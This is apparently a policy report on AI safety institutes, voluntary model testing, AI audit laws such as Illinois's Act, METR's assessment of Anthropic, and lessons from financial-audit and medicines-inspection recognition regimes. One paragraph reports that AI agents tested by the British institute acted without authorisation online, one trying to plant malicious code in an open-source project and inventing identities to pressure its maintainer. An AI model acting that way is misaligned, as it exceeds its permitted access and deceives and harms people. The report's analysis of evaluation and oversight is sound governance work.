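By May 2026 the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. It also wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running tests, which several other institutes use, including the American one. Institutes that run the same software can repeat each other's tests more easily.

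The institutes' access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing whether models can hack, which is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In Britain, only new legislation could oblige a developer to hand over a model.

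Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, described in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The institute had given the agents internet access without actively monitoring them. Its own team found the problem and published an account. A foreign government might have less confidence in the institute's caution after this, though the disclosure gives it some reason to trust the institute more to report its own failures.

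### How governments have set them up

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The table compares it with two other institutes and the AI Office.

| Feature | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | Singapore AI Safety Institute | EU AI Office |
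| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Nanyang Technological University | European Commission |
| Head | A director, with no statutory term | NIST's director, acting since July 2026 | An executive director at the university | No protection against early removal |
| Budget | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Government research funding | Part of the EU's yearly budget |
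| Legal basis | Government decision | Commerce secretary's directives | Government designation in 2024 | AI Act |
| Publication | Research and some test results | Reportedly told in June 2026 to stop reports on leading models | Research and joint test reports | Must publish decisions on violations |
| Power to compel developers | None | None | None | Can demand documents, enter premises and impose fines |

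*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Japan set up its institute inside a public agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea set up its own inside a state-funded electronics research institute. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister run such an institute, but the ministry keeps the power to investigate companies.

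None of the bodies in the table would meet the EU's independence standard for data protection authorities. The British and American ones belong to departments run by politicians, just as Austria's data protection regulator belonged to the Chancellery. Singapore's is based at a university, which puts some distance between its testers and ministers, though the government still pays for the work.

Medicines inspectors seem a fairer comparison, because the institutes mostly report facts and leave the decisions to others. But most institutes would struggle to meet that standard too. The FDA's criteria for recognising an inspectorate include legal authority to inspect and sufficient resources. The British institute may be the best-funded, but it cannot enter a laboratory or demand access to a model. An FDA-style assessor would have to drop the requirement for legal authority or replace it, for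 example with a binding contract with each developer.

### The network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It now works mostly on how to measure what a model does, which is easier to agree on than how much risk to accept, especially for governments that disagree about regulation.

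The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice, mostly for outside evaluators, on choosing benchmarks, recording results and keeping evaluations comparable. The advice, as described, does not commit members to accept each other's results.

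Between November 2024 and July 2025 the members also ran three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They measured its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and whether it made up facts that were not in a given text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results.

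The second test covered two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. People and AI models graded the answers, and the AI graders' reliability also varied. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* dates the announcement to 11 February 2025.

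Britain, Singapore and Japan led the third test, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The test covered AI agents, which plan a course of action and use tools, and looked at fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The participants focused mainly on problems of method and did not try to rank the models. The United States belongs to the network but is not among the nine participants listed in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

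Singapore and South Korea have also run their own 12-task test of whether agents can do routine office and customer service work without leaking data. Singapore AISI reports that agents sometimes completed a task correctly but still mishandled the data. An evaluator who checked only task completion would have missed these leaks. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* adds that human reviewers confirmed the general direction of the results but disagreed with the AI graders on some judgments. AI models also played the customers, and some misled the agents.

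Two honest institutes can report very different numbers for the same model without either making a mistake. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a certain hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. If another allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the expected rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Results also depend on the tools the model may use, the instructions it receives and who grades the answers. This matters for recognition because a government cannot properly interpret a foreign result without knowing these choices, including the number of attempts.

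The joint tests are the closest thing in AI to the audits that the FDA observed before it recognised Europe's inspectorates. They can help institutes agree on methods, but they offer little evidence about whether an institute would report an unwelcome result about a developer from its own country.

### The case for accepting one another's tests

Under mutual recognition, one institute would test a model and the others would accept the result instead of repeating the work. Without it, a developer that sells worldwide could face similar questions from ten sets of testers in the short time before a release.

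Duplicate testing is wasteful because good testers are scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the British institute's technical staff its "most critical asset" and note that it recruits them at lower salaries than companies pay. If every institute checked whether the same model helps with biological weapons, few people might be left to check how it behaves in Kiswahili, which the results of the second joint test suggest is worth doing.

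Security is probably the strongest argument for having one or two trusted institutes run the dangerous tests. A thorough test may need a version of the model without safeguards, and every additional government with access to that version is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. The risk grows with the model's abilities. Developers could also agree to this arrangement more easily than to testing by all ten institutes.

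Countries without a large AI industry would gain the most from using other institutes' results. A developer has little commercial reason to give Kenya's institute early access to a model, but Kenya could still use a result from Britain or Japan if it had some reason to trust the result.

### Changing mandates and national interests

An institute can change its purpose soon after another government decides to trust it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A partner that had relied on it for those subjects would have had to look elsewhere. A few months later, the Trump administration renamed the American institute and gave it a mission that put more weight on national security, innovation and competitiveness, as Wählisch notes.

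The American mandate now contains a direct conflict of interest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign regulator deciding whether to restrict an American model would therefore rely on testing by a body whose job includes arguing against restrictions, even if different staff do the testing and the arguing.

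Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of getting it. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. An official cited by Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent head in November.

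In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. ABC News then reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

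These accounts do not show that anyone has changed a finding. But under the Court of Justice's reasoning in the German case, the risk alone would count against a data protection authority. Congress has not protected the centre's head by statute, though it might be able to, since the Supreme Court left open the status of bodies that only investigate and report.

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt cannot have covered everything, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Results on American models may be more sensitive because they could show attackers what to try, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it. Still,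 if an institute publishes reports on rival countries' models but not on those of its own country's developers, other countries have little reason to be reassured when it reports no problems with the latter.

The same interests can keep foreign institutes from testing a model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked developers to withhold new models from Britain, and that a British official confirmed the story. A senior American official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first and that these were "American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model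 for testing there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

A government worried about cyberattacks understandably wants to see a model first. But this points to the main difficulty with mutual recognition in AI, which is that the institute with the best access to a model usually belongs to the government with the most at stake in the developer's success. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an "honest broker" because it is neither of the two AI superpowers. That would resolve the doubt about national interest, but only as long as American companies and the American government give Britain access to the models.

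### Voluntary access and secret methods

Dependence on developers also weakens an institute's independence from industry. Wählisch points out that an institute needs access to private models and could lose future access if it criticises a developer too forcefully. This is a form of prior compliance, with the company taking the place of the minister. Statutory rules on appointments or dismissal would not prevent it, because the company can exert this pressure without removing anyone.

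An institute that tests several developers' models is probably less exposed to pressure from any one of them, because it can continue its work if that developer withdraws. Publishing the names of developers that refuse access would also discourage refusal. Both remedies are partial, and few developers have the most advanced models.

A further objection is that the accepting country often cannot see how the institute ran the test. Canada's institute has published a case for maximum transparency, but with exceptions for material such as dangerous biological data, cyberattack datasets and effective ways around safeguards. The exceptions are justified because criminals could use the material, and a developer's next model might learn the test questions from its training data and then score well without being any safer. But they cover the tests that matter most to another government.

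Confidential sharing between institutes could solve part of this. A foreign tester could watch an evaluation, as FDA staff watched European audits, and inspect the logs without taking a copy of the dataset. The May 2026 American agreements allow testing in classified environments, where observers would need security clearance. Observers from allied countries could get clearance more easily than observers from Kenya. A recognition system that depends on clearance would probably include fewer countries than the network.

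### What recognition could change in law

France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited time to ask first what decision their work will inform, and for whom. When AI institutes recognise each other's tests, there is often no such decision. The FDA can recognise a French inspection because American law requires medicines to meet manufacturing rules, and an inspection is evidence that they do. For most AI institutes there is no comparable rule, so if Japan's institute accepted a British test of an American model, the powers of Japanese officials would not change.

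Such recognition could still save work and help a government warn its own banks or ministries. It could also mislead, because a developer could advertise a test that ten governments recognise even if its model is no safer. Wählisch notes that companies can cite government testing in their reports without disclosing the findings or whether the testers were satisfied with the response.

Legal effect would need a law or contract that refers to the tests, and there are a few places where that could happen:

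- **The EU's AI Act.** Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, and the European Commission can carry out its own evaluations. It could use a report from London or Seoul as evidence while keeping the decision for itself.
- **Government purchasing.** NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluation of AI at the purchasing stage. A ministry elsewhere could require a test by a recognised institute before it buys a model.
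- **National regulators.** Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and Wählisch asks which authority could demand corrective action after it finds a serious threat. A law that lets a German regulator act on a German test result could let it act on a British one too.
- **Audit laws.** Some new laws require outside audits of AI developers, but these mainly concern private evaluators.

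Recognition may be easiest in government purchasing, since a buyer can set its own terms, though governments may prefer domestic evaluation there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that some uses in critical infrastructure will need "sovereign assurance", meaning domestic firms that can evaluate models to a high standard. They propose that Britain's national accreditation service certify such firms.

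The World Trade Organization's rules on foreign test results might also apply if a country required a test for market access. But they cover goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet probably does not count as one.

Giving test results legal force would probably make voluntary testing harder to sustain. A developer may share an unfinished model with testers who can only advise it, but hesitate if a bad result could bar the model from ten markets. A government that wants results to have this force would then also need the power to compel access, and would have more reason to ask who could influence the testers.

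### Cooperation without recognition

No government appears to have recognised another's AI evaluations by accepting them in place of its own. The existing arrangements are agreements to work together. Britain and the United States signed one in April 2024, and a few months later, according to NIST, the American institute planned to work closely with the British one on safety feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes have also run joint exercises, as have Singapore and Japan, and Singapore and South Korea. The Paris declaration of 2026 comes closest to a political basis for recognition, but its signatories did not promise to accept each other's results.

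The simplest way to distinguish recognition from cooperation is to ask whether a government has given up a test it would otherwise have run, or lets a foreign result satisfy one of its own legal requirements. Sharing software or publishing a joint report does neither. Informal reliance is harder to detect, since a small institute may well skip a test because it trusts a larger one, without announcing it.

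Cooperation can stop at short notice, as it did for Britain in September 2026. Britain had no legal right of access to the American models, so it could not claim a breach. The EU-US medicines agreement leaves each side better protected, because either can inspect a factory itself if cooperation fails. A comparable promise on AI models would require a government to let a foreign institute test the products of its most valuable companies, and no member of the network has offered one.

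## Foreign auditors: financial audit rules and the new AI audit laws

AI safety institutes belong to governments, but many of the people who examine AI developers will be private auditors whom the developers choose and often pay. Financial audit already works this way. A company pays an accounting firm to check its annual accounts and give an opinion on whether they are fair. If the company also sells shares abroad, investors there depend on an auditor whom their own regulator may never have dealt with.

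Regulators mostly decide whether to rely on foreign auditors by judging the public body that oversees them. An audit oversight body registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and disciplines those that fall short. If country B trusts country A's oversight body, it can leave the supervision of A's audit firms to that body.

### The EU's tests for foreign audit oversight

Article 45 of the EU's *Directive 2006/43/EC*, usually called the Audit Directive, requires the foreign auditor of a non-EU company whose shares or bonds trade on an EU market to register in the EU country concerned and submit to its inspections and penalties. Under Article 46, that country can waive these duties only on the basis of reciprocity, and only if the auditor's home system meets requirements equivalent to those that Articles 29, 30 and 32 set for EU countries. The European Commission can decide on equivalence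 for the whole EU.

Those articles require public oversight, regular inspections and effective penalties. They also set rules to keep oversight bodies independent of auditors. Anyone who has carried out audits, held voting rights in an audit firm or worked for one in the previous three years may not help run an oversight body. The body's funding must be free from undue influence by auditors, and an inspector must wait three years before reviewing a former employer. The European Union amended the directive in 2014 to make the oversight bodies more independent and give them stronger powers to investigate and punish.

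The directive has no comparable rules to protect an oversight body from ministers. Germany's oversight body is part of a federal office under the economics ministry. After the Court of Justice's rulings of 2010 and 2012, that arrangement would be hard to defend for a data protection authority.

Article 47 covers working papers, the notes and evidence behind an auditor's opinion. An oversight body needs them to tell whether the auditor did the work. EU countries may send them to a foreign authority if the Commission has found that authority adequate and the two sides have a reciprocal arrangement. The foreign officials must keep the papers confidential and use them only for oversight. An EU country can still refuse if sending the papers would harm its sovereignty, security or public order, or if its courts are already dealing with the same matter.

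### Europe's recognition of the American regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Until then, American audit firms had largely reviewed each other. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, appoints the PCAOB's five members, only two of whom may be accountants by profession.

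The European Commission's current decisions on the United States date from 22 July 2022. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1298*, the Commission accepts American audit oversight as equivalent under Article 46, and in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1297*, it finds the PCAOB and the SEC adequate to receive working papers under Article 47. Both decisions run until the end of July 2028, according to Agence Europe's *Extension of equivalence and adequacy granted to US statutory audit authorities*.

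In the first of these, the European Commission names "mutual reliance on each other's oversight systems" as the ultimate objective, which the two sides have not reached. European firms that audit companies listed in New York must still register with the PCAOB, which still inspects them, often jointly with the national oversight body. The United States thus relies less on European oversight than Europe does on American oversight. Britain, which had left the EU by then, was more generous and granted the two American bodies adequacy for an indefinite period (Corporate Law and Governance, *UK*, 2022).

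Audit recognition can also depend on data protection. The European Union's 2025 decision on Britain's audit authority requires transfers of personal data in working papers to comply with the GDPR and refers to Britain's data adequacy decision for the safeguards. If Britain lost its adequacy decision, its audit authority would need another legal route for those transfers.

The PCAOB would do badly on the tests that the Court of Justice applies to data regulators. Congress had allowed the SEC to remove PCAOB members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. In June 2021, less than five months after a change of president, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke, and announced that it would seek candidates for all five seats. Thirteen months later, the European Commission renewed its recognition of the PCAOB for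 six years. The Commission's announcement, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Commission extends equivalence and adequacy of US audit competent authorities*, cites good cooperation with the American authorities.

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) likewise requires its members to be independent of the audit profession. They must also have ultimate responsibility for regular inspections of the firms that audit companies of public interest. The charter that IFIAR (2013) adopted counts audit firms and professional bodies as part of the profession. Neither these requirements nor the charter make independence from the government a condition of membership. IFIAR's *Core Principles for Independent Audit Regulators* set out a fuller standard, but a regulator can join without having implemented them. The forum has 57 members, and the European Commission attends as an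 observer.

The narrower test suits the usual risk in financial auditing, which is that audit firms have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them. Enron is an example of the harm that can follow. A government mostly wants honest accounts, because its own savers hold shares in these companies. Its interest is less clear when it owns the company or wants foreigners to invest in national firms whose books they cannot check.

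### The dispute over Chinese audit firms

American law requires any firm that audits a company listed in the United States to register with the PCAOB and accept its inspections, wherever the firm is based. For more than a decade, China did not allow full inspections. It said that audit working papers might contain state secrets, and from March 2020 its securities law barred anyone from giving documents to foreign regulators without official approval. American investors in Chinese companies therefore relied on audits that no American inspector could review.

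In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had fabricated sales of about $310 million. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put more than 200 companies at risk of a trading ban.

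On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and its finance ministry under which American inspectors alone would choose which firms and audits to examine. The agreement also let them see complete, unredacted working papers, keep the information they needed, and interview the auditors. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the mainland arm of KPMG and the Hong Kong arm of PwC. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding. It can make a new one if China obstructs access again.

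In seven of the eight audits they reviewed, the inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion it signed. No one could have found these faults by reading the published opinions. Eight audits are too few to estimate audit quality across China, and the PCAOB tends to pick risky ones.

In January 2011, by contrast, the European Commission had included China in a list of ten countries whose audit oversight it considered equivalent to the EU's, although Chinese auditors answer to the finance ministry and the securities regulator, both parts of the government. American officials could not confirm the quality of the same oversight because they could not see the audit papers. Their dispute with China was about access throughout. The PCAOB did not ask China to make its regulators more independent, and the agreement left them as they were. The PCAOB got access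 because it could threaten to close the American market to Chinese companies, which few other regulators could do.

### Who may audit an AI developer

Three recent instruments call for outsiders to examine the developers of the most capable AI models, but only the one in Illinois makes an annual audit a statutory requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of these developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have otherwise similar laws without the mandate.

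Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires some AI developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which are developers' own published plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in the safety of such models.

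The Act defines auditor independence in financial terms. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the fee depend on the result. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. The Act does not bar the auditor from selling the developer other services, limit how many years it may serve, or stop its staff from leaving to work for the developer.

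The audit mainly checks whether a company does what it promised. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer set its own risk thresholds, so a developer with lenient thresholds could pass. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) nevertheless calls the audit a significant change, because earlier rules relied on companies' own accounts of their compliance.

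The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is closer to product testing. It is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The code's criteria for a qualified evaluator cover expertise, information security and confidentiality.

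The exception for a failed search is realistic, since few organisations can do this work. But the developer runs the search and decides who qualifies, so it has some discretion to conclude that nobody does.

The White House accord of September 2026 is the least specific of the three. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge by companies to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An evaluator tests models, while an auditor checks a company's conduct, and a company could apparently choose either. The six companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check the controls against.

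| Feature | Illinois Act | EU code of practice | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Statute, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Voluntary |
| Timing | Annual audits from 2028 | Since 2025 | Auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | Severe risks from a model | Left open between audit and evaluation |
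| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What protects independence | No financial interests, no fee that depends on the result | The evaluator must be independent and qualified | The pledge calls for independence |

Section 17 of the Illinois Act also contains a limited recognition rule. It requires a state agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are substantially equivalent to the Act or stricter, and a developer that follows one of them counts as complying with Illinois law. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits on terms at least as strict as the Act's. The rule covers only federal law, so a developer could not satisfy it with an audit under Canadian or European law.

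### Payment, selection and cooling-off periods

Financial regulators have worked for decades to keep auditors independent of their clients, and their rules are more detailed than those for AI. In American listed companies, a committee of outside directors hires and pays the auditor, rather than the managers whose figures are being audited. The partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years. If a client hires someone into a senior finance post within a year of their working on its audit, it must usually change audit firms.

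The EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley compares with the Illinois law, applies similar rules to audits of very large online platforms. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit's subject, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules already apply to some companies that also develop AI, so lawmakers could copy them fairly easily.

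*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the developer. It also grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest grade roughly matches the outside testing that developers allow today, and the highest is meant to be strong enough for agreements between governments. These grades would help with recognition because a foreign ministry could see at once how much access an auditor had. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send a model questions will miss faults that the model's internal workings or training records would reveal.

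The best evidence on payment and selection comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 factories that normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment cannot show how much each of these changes mattered, and testing a chimney is easier to standardise than auditing an AI company. Still, the results are a strong reason to doubt auditors whom the audited company picks and pays. Illinois, the EU code and the White House accord all let the developer choose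 its auditor.

AI evaluators have dealt with the payment problem in different ways. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to models and the usage credits to run them. METR still depends on developers, because it cannot assess an unreleased model unless the developer grants access.

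The consulting company Accenture has much closer business ties to its client. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic writes that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture may well meet that condition, but it would have to explain how it can publish a damaging finding about a product that part of its business depends on. It is also unclear whether shared investment on this scale counts as a "financial interest" under the Illinois Act, since the Act does not define the term.

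Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial audit, but AI safety has no established set of its own.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

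The fullest recent example of outside access to a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

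Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, though, the team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier one. The main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

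The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that information. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

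This arrangement protected METR's judgement fairly well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR publicly disagreed with part of what the company had told the public in August. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. Brinsa adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. An evaluator anxious to please would probably not have mentioned the difference.

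But readers, whether in California or abroad, cannot check the conclusion. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how it speeds up its research could help its competitors do the same. However, the company could give the same reason for redacting almost any awkward figure, and outsiders cannot tell when that reason is genuine.

An audit can have value even when its evidence is secret. Investors never see the working papers behind a company's accounts, but they can rely on the auditor's opinion partly because the PCAOB may inspect those papers, and the firm knows it. No public inspector can review METR's redacted evidence to check whether METR misjudged the data or softened its wording to keep its access.

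Since October, six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic with company equipment, and Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank regulator because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to its regulator. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably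 disqualify METR.

The point about authority is hard to answer. A company that invites an evaluator in can also end its access, and no contract gives METR the legal powers of a bank supervisor. The point about social ties is weaker as an objection to the whole organisation. Rules for accountants usually deal with a personal conflict by taking the conflicted person off the audit, and METR could do the same. A rule that nobody at an evaluator may know people at the AI companies would exclude many of the few experts who can do the work.

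### Oversight of the AI auditors

No public body appears to register, inspect and discipline the organisations that audit the developers of the most capable models. The Illinois Act does not create one. Its penalties apply only to developers, not to auditors that sign careless reports. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the audit reports, but with the developer's redactions.

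The Act would also make it difficult to inspect the auditors later. The auditor must get access to unredacted material, but to protect trade secrets and security the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The working papers could therefore leave out most of the evidence, which would stay with the developer. This limits the risk of theft, a serious concern with models that could help attackers, but an inspector who wanted to recheck an audit would need the developer's cooperation as well as the auditor's.

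Some existing bodies do part of the job. In the EU, national authorities monitor the notified bodies that check high-risk AI systems, but notified bodies do not evaluate general-purpose models for severe risks. Accreditation bodies, which assess certifiers against international standards, can now use ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for organisations that certify companies' management of AI. Anthropic obtained a certificate of this general kind from an accredited firm in January 2025. Such a certificate confirms that a company has procedures for managing AI risks, but does not assess whether a particular model is safe.

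*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, 2022) proposed an oversight board with the power to accredit AI auditors and arrange their access. Britain's national accreditation service could become a similar body if the government adopts Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal that it certify firms that evaluate advanced models.

Until a body like that exists, a foreign state has no overseer to assess under anything resembling Article 46, but it can still use individual reports. A ministry in Ottawa could read METR's assessment as it would any expert's opinion, taking into account who paid, what the evaluators saw and what the company removed. A government might also trust some evaluators more from direct experience. METR, for example, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Using one report would not commit the ministry to anything, and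 a developer could not demand that it accept the next.

The ministry could also register foreign AI auditors, as Article 45 of the EU's audit directive provides for financial auditors from countries without equivalent oversight. It would then need to inspect their work using evidence held in an American company's offices. The US government might refuse access on security grounds, much as China did for years, and the EU directive allows security as a reason to withhold working papers. The United States overcame China's refusal by threatening to bar Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Canada has no comparable leverage over the American developers whose models its companies and ministries already use.

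## What the cases share, and criteria for recognising AI oversight

Governments apply different tests of independence to foreign overseers. Under EU law a foreign data regulator is supposed to be independent of its own government. A European medicines inspectorate won American recognition by showing that its inspectors were competent and that it managed conflicts of interest. The table compares these regimes with three others.

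| Regime | What the accepting side recognises | Independence from whom | Evidence | Who decides | How recognition ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data adequacy | A country's data protection law, courts and regulator | Industry and the regulator's own government | Mainly statutes and written commitments | European Commission, after an opinion from the data protection authorities and a vote by member states | The Commission repeals or suspends it, the Court of Justice annuls it, or it expires |
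| EU-US medicines inspections | Factory inspection reports | In practice, manufacturers | Observed audits, sample reports, training files, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire | Each side assesses the other | Either side suspends an inspectorate in writing |
| Product testing agreements | Reports and certificates from listed laboratories | No fixed rule, since the main test is competence | The exporting government's choice of laboratory, often with accreditation | Both sides | Suspension, after a challenge to the laboratory's competence |
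| EU audit equivalence | Another country's inspection and discipline of auditors | The audit profession | Rules on oversight and a record of cooperation | European Commission | The decision expires or the Commission withdraws it |
| AI safety institutes | Nothing yet, though they share methods and tests | No agreed rule | Joint exercises | Nobody | Either side stops cooperating |

The EU's data rules set the highest standard for regulator independence, but assessments under them rest on some of the weakest evidence. FDA staff accompanied auditors on factory inspections before recognising an EU inspectorate, while the Commission judged South Korea's regulator mainly from its statute. The difference is partly practical, because outsiders cannot observe a regulator's decision not to open a case.

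### Why some tests are stricter than others

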